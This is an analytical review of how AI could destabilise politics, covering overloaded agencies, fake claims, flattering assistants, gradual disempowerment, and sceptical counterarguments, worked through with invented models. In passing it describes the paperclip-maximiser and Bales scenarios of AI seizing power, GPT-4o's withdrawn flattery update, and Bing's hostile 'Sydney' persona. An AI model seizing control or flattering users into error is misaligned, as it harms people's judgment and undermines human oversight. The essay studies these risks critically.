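The main framework comes from *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). It uses the idea that a government processes information in a loop, which it borrows from the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch. In the input stage, citizens tell the state what they want by voting, commenting, suing or protesting. In the processing stage, officials, judges and legislators turn these demands into decisions. In the feedback stage, the state announces and explains its decisions, so that citizens can object or vote differently next time.

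The loop can fail in six ways. The last column of the table links each failure to a sign of destabilisation and is an addition to the original scheme.

| Failure mode | What happens | Most direct sign |
|---|---|---|
| Congested bureaucracy | People send in more than officials can read | Lost state capacity |
| Epistemic flood | Doubtful claims arrive faster than anyone can check them | Contested results |
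| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on similar models and make the same mistakes | None directly |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants confirm what each user already thinks | Contested results, unrest |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Weakened checks |
| Normative centralisation | Developers' rules shape how a government's AI reasons | Weakened checks |

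Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all six would persist even if every model were aligned, meaning that it did what its users intended and respected human values. For example, a developer can train a model not to write abusive comments, but a million polite, relevant comments can still stop an agency from working without breaking any rule.

### More comments than an agency can read

Easier access increased demand for public services even before chatbots. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the overload that chatbots can cause as a congestion game, in which people share officials' limited attention and each person's use leaves less for the others.

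In an invented example, 100 lobby groups want to influence a new rule. Officials can read 200 comments, and if more arrive, they pick 200 at random. Each comment they read is worth 100 euros to the group that sent it. Writing a comment by hand costs 99 euros in staff time. If each group sends two, the officials can read them all, and no group gains by sending a third.

A chatbot now cuts the cost of a comment to 2 euros. If every group still sent two, each would come out 196 euros ahead. But a group that sends ten while the others send two gets 9.6 of them read on average and comes out about 942 euros ahead. The others have the same reason to send more. With n groups, R comments read, a value v for each one read and a cost c for each one sent, the growth stops when each group sends

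k = vR(n − 1) / (cn²).

With these numbers, k is 99, so the agency receives 9,900 comments. Officials still read two from each group on average, and each group still gains 2 euros overall, as it did before the chatbot, because the groups spend everything they save on extra comments. A citizen who writes one comment by hand used to be almost certain that someone would read it, but now the chance is about one in 50.

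The example exaggerates the problem, because a group gains little from having officials read the same point twice. But it shows why asking groups to send less is unlikely to work.

The agency could charge 97 euros per comment. This would bring the cost back to 99 euros and the number of comments back to 200, but many citizens would not pay 97 euros to object to a rule.

It could also filter out machine-written text. Suppose that 500 citizens write by hand alongside the 9,900 generated comments. A filter that catches 95% of the generated comments and wrongly rejects 10% of the handwritten ones leaves 495 generated comments and 450 handwritten ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% but wrongly rejects 30% leaves 99 generated comments and 350 handwritten ones, so it discards the comments of 150 citizens. Both filters would also reject someone who has a real objection but needs a chatbot's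 help to write it down.

A limit of two comments per sender works best in the example, restoring the old queue and leaving each group 196 euros ahead. To enforce it, the agency has to know who is writing. Schmitz and colleagues report that over 100 jurisdictions have some system of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. A limit on the number of comments also would not prevent 4,000-page submissions.

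*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies use AI to group comments by issue and answer each issue once. Sending the same argument 99 times would then bring no extra attention. But agencies would still count duplicates as a sign of public concern, so senders would have a reason to keep producing them unless agencies also checked the senders' identities.

In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by introducing their own AI tools, mostly for one step of the work. Redesigning a whole service can take years, so an already overloaded government will probably turn to fees and restrictions first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that some agencies will go further and seek rules that in effect suspend their duty to respond.

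Overload is nevertheless unlikely to bring down a government by itself. Schmitz and colleagues expect restrictions to contain most surges, as they have in the past. Activists already used this tactic after the 2020 US election, when they sent local election offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. The more likely harm is that agencies keep working but hear from fewer ordinary people.

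### Claims that arrive faster than corrections

The same imbalance affects news. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but investigators in several states had to trace them. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president calling for surrender. People quickly recognised it as fake, but his government still had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of Russia's invasion.

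This could lead to a contested result. Suppose an election office can check 20 claims of fraud a day. It can handle 15 new claims a day without delay, but if 30 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After two weeks of counting votes, 140 claims are unanswered and a new one waits a week. A losing candidate can then cite the 140 unanswered claims to question the count, even if every claim is false.

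The office could start with the fastest-spreading claims, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that flooded platforms rank material by signals that are easy to manipulate, such as repetition and watch time. Correcting a claim also requires finding its variants, establishing where it came from, writing a reply and getting that reply to the people who saw the claim.

In both real cases, however, the authorities identified the fake, and neither government lost control. The cases show that refuting fakes takes a lot of effort, but not that fakes destabilise a country.

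### Shared errors and hardened views

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a proof that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 voters face a question with a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

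Even a minority of followers makes the majority much less reliable. If 21 voters follow the source and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 71% of the time. When the source is wrong, at least 51 of those 80 must be right for the majority to be right, and on average only 48 are.

Belief homogenisation poses a danger in politics like the one that arises when firms share one hiring program. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that language models produce a narrower range of ideas than human writers do. Journalists, politicians and voters increasingly consult the same few models. Competition may push developers to build more original models for scientists, but that pressure is weak in government offices and law firms, which often prefer safe and consistent wording.

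Voters have never been fully independent, because they watch the same news. The paper argues that AI assistants could make them less so, because an assistant is involved in far more of a person's day than a newspaper is, and its conversations are private, so no competitor can publicly correct its mistakes.

A shared source can also make voters more likely to be right. If each voter is right only 52% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 66% of the time. They would do better if they all followed a source that is right 90% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, and many political disputes are about values.

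AI assistants could also entrench users' existing political views. Developers train assistants partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. An assistant that remembers a user's politics could keep supplying arguments for them, and after months of such conversations the user may be less likely to accept a correction.

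An invented rule helps to show which effect wins. Put opinions on a scale with the model's default view at 0, and let x be a user's position. The assistant's answer is at kgx, where k is how far it adapts to the user (from 0 to 1) and g is how much it exaggerates the user's view. After each conversation, the user moves a tenth of the way towards the answer, so the new position is

x(0.9 + 0.1kg).

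Opinions converge if kg is below 1 and move apart if it is above 1. If the assistant doesn't adapt at all (k = 0), two users who start at −6 and 6 move to about −2 and 2 after ten conversations. If it adapts fully (k = 1) and exaggerates by half (g = 1.5), they end up near −10 and 10. With that much exaggeration, opinions move apart once k exceeds two-thirds.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the outcome is hard to predict and expect it to depend on how personalised assistants become, how firmly people hold their views, and whether agreeable assistants earn more money. Both effects could also occur at once. People might drift towards the model's default on questions they have hardly thought about and become more stubborn on those they care about most.

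Hardened views destabilise politics more directly than shared errors do, because voters who only hear their own views confirmed may find it hard to believe that their side lost an election. Shared errors would at first look like healthy agreement.

### Decisions that nobody can check

The two remaining failure modes concern the state's own use of AI. If an official refuses someone a benefit, a court can question the official under oath. A model can generate an explanation for its decision, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the decision, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check. Human officials also hide their reasons or act on intuition, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI is worse because one system can also make millions of decisions, too many to review individually, and trade secrets may keep investigators from examining the model. Regulators face the same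 obstacles when they investigate companies.

Normative centralisation happens when governments rely on AI supplied by others. Most countries can't train a leading model, so they depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. America can already pressure other countries by threatening to cut off access to systems it controls, such as GPS. A language model also follows its developer's written rules about which topics and arguments are acceptable. A ministry that uses the model to draft policy therefore adopts some of those rules without voters' approval.

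As a remedy, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose running several models side by side and making them easy to replace. A government that did this could withstand a threat from any one developer, but it would gain less if the models all had the same blind spots.

### Rules that a later ruler can exploit

Setting clear criteria and keeping records can let people check decisions that they otherwise couldn't, but Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that these measures can also help a later autocrat.

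Since a language model's output is uncertain, governments check it with standard tests that either pass an action or flag it for review. Peterson calls the line between passing and flagging the "alignment surface". Stable tests make an openly illegal act easier to detect, but they also let an insider whose proposal is flagged reword it and try again until it passes. In an older bureaucracy, a leader who wanted to turn a regulator against opponents had to win over many officials, any of whom could refuse or talk to the press.

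Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of getting a harmful but legal-looking measure through and keeping it in place. With 20 attempts in each of 10 offices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If officials may submit only two versions in each office, that chance falls below 10%.

In Peterson's model, the probability that democracy fails once an autocrat has taken office is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ₀ − ηxs).

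- F₀ is the probability that open abuse succeeds. It falls as rules and records improve.
- x is the share of official decisions that pass through the AI system.
- s is how standardised the tests are, from 0 to 1.
- η is how easily insiders can exploit the tests. Safeguards lower it.
- μ₀ covers quiet abuse that would be possible without the system.

For illustration, let μ₀ = 0, η = 1 and F₀ = 0.6(1 − s)². These are invented values, and they give the following probabilities of failure:

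| Standardisation (s) | AI system handles half of decisions | AI system handles all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 63% |

The first steps towards standard rules help a great deal because they deter open abuse. Later steps deter little more but keep making the tests easier to learn. A government that routes everything through AI can't choose freely from the last column, because its staff could never review so many borderline cases by hand. It has to standardise almost fully, which here leaves it slightly worse off than with no standard rules.

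When Peterson's model treats the two effects separately, better records for outside overseers always reduce the risk, while tests that insiders can learn always increase it. Peterson therefore doesn't conclude that governments should keep fewer records. The useful safeguards are instead limits on how often officials can try out drafts, separation between those who test a policy and those who carry it out, and courts that can quickly reverse policies that got through. Governments may be slow to build these, since a budget crisis can expand AI use within months and later governments may undo only part of the expansion.

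Clear rules can also shrink the grey area that allows legal-looking abuse. Peterson acknowledges that if they shrink it fast enough, the danger from further standardisation disappears. The paper contains no data on this, but it predicts, among other things, that after a change of government, agencies with more standardised AI systems will take more decisions that pass every internal check but meet strong objections from outside.

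### Rulers who shape opinion

An elected ruler also needs public support, and AI may make that support cheaper to win. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite, such as a governing party, that needs a majority for whichever of two policies it prefers. The elite can pay to change people's minds, and its own preference may change later.

If the elite has no rival, it never pushes opinion away from an even split, and it often pushes opinion towards one. Suppose that 58% of people support the current policy, and that moving opinion by d percentage points in a year costs d². If the elite has to change course next year, moving opinion 8 points at once will cost 64, whereas moving it 4 points this year and 4 next year will cost only 32. A divided public insures the elite against having to change course, because it can then win a majority for either policy with little persuasion.

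The elite does nothing if the majority is too large to be worth shifting. For example, if getting its way is worth 100, it will move opinion by at most 10 points to win a vote, so it won't try to divide a 68% majority, which would take a shift of about 18 points. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the elite will move opinion by up to 20 points, and dividing that majority becomes worthwhile.

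When two rival elites take turns in power, each wants to leave behind a majority that the other can't afford to overturn. That takes about 60% support at the original cost of persuasion and about 70% at a quarter of that cost, so cheaper persuasion can produce more agreement. But if persuasion becomes so cheap that a rival can shift opinion by 50 points, no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, low costs push opinion towards an even split.

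In this model, polarisation means only that people are evenly divided on one yes-or-no question, not that they hate each other. An even split could still contribute to contested results, since a narrow margin is easier to dispute. Only the elite in power can influence opinion in the model, so it leaves out resistance from the opposition. It also assumes that AI makes persuasion cheaper at the scale of a whole country, which experiments on individual conversations can't establish.

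### From job loss to votes and unrest

Job loss from AI could destabilise politics even if no public institution used AI. In the grievance theory, AI takes over a worker's job or makes it less skilled. The worker loses income, and often status and purpose, and blames someone for it. A party or movement then turns that blame into votes or protest.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's extreme prediction that workers with nothing left to sell would lose their stake in the system and society would move towards revolution or authoritarian control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that countries' safety nets, designed for temporary unemployment or the decline of one industry, may not cope if many industries shed workers at once.

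Earlier waves of automation tended to increase support for right-wing populists, even where welfare payments were available. If workers cared only about money, those who lost out should have turned to parties that promise redistribution instead. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) looks for the explanation in what people get from work besides pay.

The study surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. One in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but that it might not replace what they lose.

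The theory fits less well with the finding that workers who cared most about status asked for the least money to leave their jobs, typically 60% of their salary. Jacobs suggests that they expected to look for status elsewhere, and more than half said they would seek other work or start a business. Answers to a hypothetical offer are also weak evidence of how angry people would be if they were dismissed, because leaving by choice with an income is very different.

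Government policy can interrupt the path from AI use to political instability at several points. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of response. Governments can restrict how employers use AI, which could prevent some of the losses to workers. They can train workers for other jobs, or compensate those who lose out. They can also promote AI, in the hope that growth creates better work.

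Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people lose their jobs, half find nothing comparable, 40% of those blame the political system, and a quarter of these switch to an extremist party. Multiplying these figures gives the party 5,000 extra votes. If training halves the share who find nothing comparable, the number falls to 2,500. The calculation omits people who keep their jobs but fear losing them, and there may be many more people in that group.

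Chueri and Törnberg studied 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the remedies that politicians mentioned for AI's effects on work, 55% involved promoting AI and only 2% involved compensation. Radical-right parties, which attract many workers exposed to automation, mostly joined the mainstream right in presenting AI as an opportunity. The radical left called most clearly for restrictions.

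This suggests that the link between blame and votes is still weak for AI, though politicians have barely begun to discuss the subject. The link could also form without anyone mentioning AI, if parties persuade displaced workers to blame immigrants or a distant elite.

### Two objections and the replies

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer two objections to their framework. The first is that better alignment will solve these problems. They reply that alignment makes a model serve the people who operate it, but that this doesn't guarantee a good result when millions of people use such models at once.

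The reply is convincing for overload, since each person who appeals in good faith deserves a good letter, but less so for belief reinforcement. A model that flatters people into error arguably isn't aligned, and OpenAI treated GPT-4o's flattery as a fault to correct. Unreliable explanations are also partly a fault of the model. Developers could stop some organised campaigns too, because they can see when one customer generates 20,000 comments.

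The second objection is that societies will adapt by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. The paper accepts that history partly supports this, but argues that AI gives institutions years to adjust instead of the decades they used to have. It doesn't measure how fast institutions can change. Governments had already responded in 56% of the flooding cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and the responses seemed to work, though most were small.

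A framework of failure modes also leaves out how AI could benefit democracy. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, list benefits alongside risks. AI can, for instance, translate between citizens who speak different languages, or summarise thousands of comments and find points of agreement. Under their scheme, one use of AI can count as both a benefit and a risk, which suits the use of chatbots to write appeals. Readers can't use the scheme to determine which effect is larger, because it classifies cases and is not a tested model of causes.

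## The erosion view: small losses that add up

A country can usually survive overloaded agencies, disputed elections and lost jobs. On the erosion view, enough moderate harms like these could together cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. They might wear down society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, or take away ordinary people's influence over how society works. These are separate arguments because either could happen without the other. For example, a country could keep working smoothly after its citizens have lost control of it.

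### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who fear that AI could cause one have usually imagined a sudden event. In the best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the risk of such a sudden catastrophe decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

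Her argument uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance such as an error in one AI model can spread to the systems that rely on that model, as in the cascades that the structural view describes, and a network already close to a threshold may then change abruptly. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few sectors and the damage builds up where their effects overlap, whereas in the paperclip story a single machine affects everything at once.

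Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get into most household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too distrustful to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

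The scenario is a thought experiment with invented figures. Its trigger, blackouts across three continents, would be a disaster in any society, so it is hard to see how much the earlier erosion contributed. A more convincing scenario would use a shock that society could have survived in 2025 but not in 2040.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is at best mixed evidence for irreversible collapse.

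### How one harm makes another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from more specific evidence, including research on inequality and disaster response. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

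The second step depends on some harms reducing society's capacity to deal with others. Inequality can create a group of ambitious people who can't get into the elite and so turn against it, and the resulting unrest weakens the state. Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money and staff, just as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which gives them less reason to solve the problems. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

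Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and a wave of false medical advice would each cause 10 units of harm if the health ministry could give it full attention, and 30 if not. The total harm is 20 if they happen in different years, but 40 if they happen together and the ministry can handle only one.

Bales describes three ways in which such a crisis could become existential. A few people or states could gain lasting, extreme power. Groups that hand more decisions to AI could outcompete the rest until nobody is really in charge. Or AI systems that would have failed to seize power from a healthy society could succeed against a weakened one. He calls all three speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to study.

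He also deliberately leaves out most of the good news, such as the possibility that AI helps people defend against cyberattacks more than it helps them attack. Harms can even offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. His paper therefore gives good reasons to study harms together, but it doesn't establish that their interactions would make things worse on balance.

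### A worked example

An invented example shows how small losses add up when repair is slower than harm. A society starts with a resilience of 100 and collapses if a shock equals or exceeds its remaining resilience. Each year, AI harms remove 5 points and repairs restore 3. The net loss of 2 points a year is easy to ignore, but after 20 years resilience is down to 60. A shock of 70, which the society would have survived at the start, would then cause it to collapse.

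This calculation assumes that repairs stay at 3 points a year however much resilience is lost. Suppose instead that people do more as the damage becomes visible, so that yearly repairs rise by 1 point for every 10 points of resilience lost. Once 20 points are gone, repairs reach 5 and cancel out the yearly harm. Resilience never falls below 80, so the society can survive a shock of 70 at any time.

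| How yearly repair responds to damage | Resilience after 20 years | When a shock of 70 becomes fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3 | 60 | After 15 years |
| Rises by 1 for every 10 points lost | 82 | Never |
| Rises by 1 for every 20 points lost | 74 | After 28 years |
| Falls by 1 for every 20 points lost | 34 | After 12 years |

The last row corresponds to Bales's argument that damage also reduces the capacity to repair. With these numbers, the society stays safe only if people respond to damage by repairing more than a fifteenth of it each year, on top of the usual 3 points. Nobody has measured this fraction in a real society or established whether it is positive. It probably depends on whether people notice the damage, which is harder when the economy is growing.

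### When societies no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They also do so without trying, because firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

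If AI takes over most of this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies and ministries keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better, and those that refuse fall behind, so the change can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

Wages make up about 60% of America's national income and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly produce what working people want to buy. Suppose AI makes the economy 20 times larger while the workers' share falls from 60% to 6%. Their total pay doubles, but 94% of income goes elsewhere, and firms will increasingly produce for whoever receives it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people are richer but have less influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

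The labour share has been less steady than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing that it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. The paper also estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering the labour share again. That estimate is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against their argument.

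Firms have little reason to limit automation to protect their customers' incomes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that a firm that replaces its workers with AI keeps the savings, but those workers then have less to spend, and the lost sales are spread across every firm. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss it causes and ignores the rest. A union can't correct this by bargaining with one employer, because most of the loss falls on other firms. An agreement among all the firms would be hard to sustain.

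**Taxes.** A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it could neglect its citizens and lose little, as some oil-rich states do. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that a language model processes), therefore recommends that governments pass such taxes while they still have an incentive to do so.

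The tax would protect people's incomes, but it would not restore their bargaining power and could leave them dependent on a state that does not need them. The comparison with oil is also less clear than the paper suggests. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example doesn't fully test whether strong institutions would protect democracy in a state that didn't.

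**Votes and force.** *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers worries about disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to matter less if ministers rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. The power of a vote also depends on whether a ruler can ignore the result. Today rulers who do so need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help them break up protests before they grew.

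**Culture.** Harmful ideologies have had a natural limit, because a community they ruined could no longer spread them. Ideas that AI systems can spread by themselves would not have that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and users could later make other companies' models imitate it by prompting them with a few lines of text.

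Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money for lobbying, much as tobacco firms used their profits to influence politicians and public attitudes. If it lobbies successfully against limits on automation, it can replace more people and lobby harder. Kilian's framework includes harmful feedback loops of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on the state to correct problems in the economy, or on culture to correct problems in the state, because the same incentives affect all three. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they think people can still intervene.

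### Why rulers share power

Economists studied citizens' bargaining power long before this debate. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that Western elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. Handing out money would not have been enough, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its background paper for that year's economics prize.

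In an invented case, a revolt has a 50% chance of success and would be worth 60 to the citizens if it succeeded, so it is worth 30 on average. The elite can hand over at most 10 a year, and everyone expects the threat to last only one year. A single payment of 10 is too little to prevent the revolt, but granting the right to vote would prevent it, because the vote would secure 10 a year for five years, which is worth 50. If automated policing cuts the revolt's chance of success to 10%, the revolt is worth only 6, so the elite can end the threat with one payment and keep its power.

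Some historical evidence fits the model. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, but also that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses a correction that Acemoglu and Robinson later published to the first proposition of their paper. The model explains why elites grant the vote, but taking it away from people who already have it may be much harder.

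Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that revolution is most threatening when people have little to lose by it, for instance in a recession. Mass unemployment could therefore increase citizens' bargaining power at first, a possibility the gradual accounts mostly miss. If companies replace workers with AI before governments replace police officers, people will for a time have strong reasons to revolt and still have a chance of succeeding.

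*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) attributes citizens' power to their usefulness rather than the threat they pose. Powerful people invest in schools and pay salaries because they get productive workers in return. If AI does the work, that return disappears, and the powerful may neglect the public, as rulers of resource-rich states often do. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then lay off increasingly senior employees.

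People who are economically useless can still have political power, though. Pensioners produce little, yet politicians court them because they vote. In a working democracy, a majority without jobs could vote to tax the owners of AI. The curse leads to lasting disempowerment only if people also lose the power to make their votes count, so the claim that it does so depends on something like the argument about automated force.

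### Would people let it happen?

In the most detailed critique of these accounts, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the driver of history and give too little weight to how people respond to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may or may not walk through.

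The general charge of determinism is fairly easy to answer, because both accounts describe what could happen if nobody intervenes effectively. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still change course, and Kasirzadeh offers her story as an illustration.

Jedlička also says that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and this complaint is harder to dismiss. It is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the state, the economy and culture could keep each other in check. But neither account estimates how strong such corrections would be, and in the resilience example that strength decides whether the society survives.

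Jedlička also thinks people would fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and activists have held hunger strikes against AI development. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a movement of people it has displaced.

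The accounts Jedlička criticises do include conflict. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in riots and war, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to suppress unrest. But in both, conflict either fails or makes matters worse, and it never changes the direction of the technology. The argument about security forces holds only if policing is automated before mass resistance begins. The historical evidence doesn't clearly support Jedlička either, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

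His most original point is that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe that it will. Similarly, workers may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and fear of future AI may change politics before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI's development. If a prediction of disempowerment were widely believed, people's response could then prevent it from coming true. In the resilience example, repairs could begin before there is any damage. The gradual accounts can't explain this well because they don't include people's reactions to forecasts.

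People could also come to relate to AI in opposite ways. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions might defend AI. Others might resist it because they feel it restricts their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Kulveit and colleagues can explain the attachment but say little about the resistance.

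Finally, Jedlička doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. Early decisions can also last, as when a British law of 1846 settled the standard width of railway track. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries that hold back may become weaker than those that don't. That is plausible for military power, but a country can stay poorer than its neighbours for decades without losing its independence. Their claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent is the least well supported part of the argument.

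Jedlička acknowledges most of the limits of his critique. He offers neither a predictive model nor a full procedure for building better scenarios, and he allows that gradual erosion could continue for a long time before people suddenly revolt. Some of the branches he adds, such as civil conflict, could be worse than a slow decline. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth path to disempowerment, but not to think AI is less dangerous overall.

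### What would count against the erosion view

If AI is wearing down resilience, society should recover more slowly from disruptions. Researchers could choose several kinds of disruption in advance, such as power cuts and cyberattacks on hospitals, and track how long comparable cases take to resolve. If recovery times stayed level or fell over a decade in which AI use and AI-related incidents both grew, that would be strong evidence against accumulative risk.

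Disempowerment is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. The first two mostly measure how much AI does, but people could delegate a lot to it and still get what they want.

A better test would follow countries as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. If their governments still funded schools, changed policy after elections and obeyed the courts as much as before, the proposed mechanism would be weak or wrong. Researchers could start with existing data, since the American labour share had fallen by more than nine percentage points before ChatGPT appeared.

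Defenders of the view could answer that people lose their influence only once AI has replaced most of them, so earlier data prove little. That may be true, but they would have to say in advance roughly where the threshold lies. Otherwise, nothing that happened before the catastrophe could count as evidence against the view.

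## The sceptical view: slow diffusion and adaptation

Whether small losses add up to a catastrophe depends partly on how quickly people repair the damage. Sceptics think proponents of the other views concentrate on the technology and say too little about this response. The sceptical view is that people adopt AI slowly for the most important decisions and change their rules and habits in the meantime.

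The sceptics' best argument comes from history. Bernardi and colleagues point out that collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain rose and later fell, and that speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce deaths. A forecaster who knew how many cars there would be, but not how people would respond to them, would have predicted too many deaths.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" in their sense and still transformed society. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They think AI may do serious harm along the way, including job losses in some occupations, a weaker free press and democratic backsliding, but that these harms are unlikely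 to threaten humanity's existence. Their analysis excludes military AI.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of that use, which may require new laws or a different kind of organisation. In an example from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, language models led to AI code editors, which individuals then used to create simple apps. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention but does little to speed up the later stages.

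Those stages are slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning predictions about people's futures, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, were used to make decisions about them. Most of the systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal.

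The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital might therefore be cautious about the next such tool, but the case also counts against the sceptics, because hospitals were already using this one when its faults were discovered.

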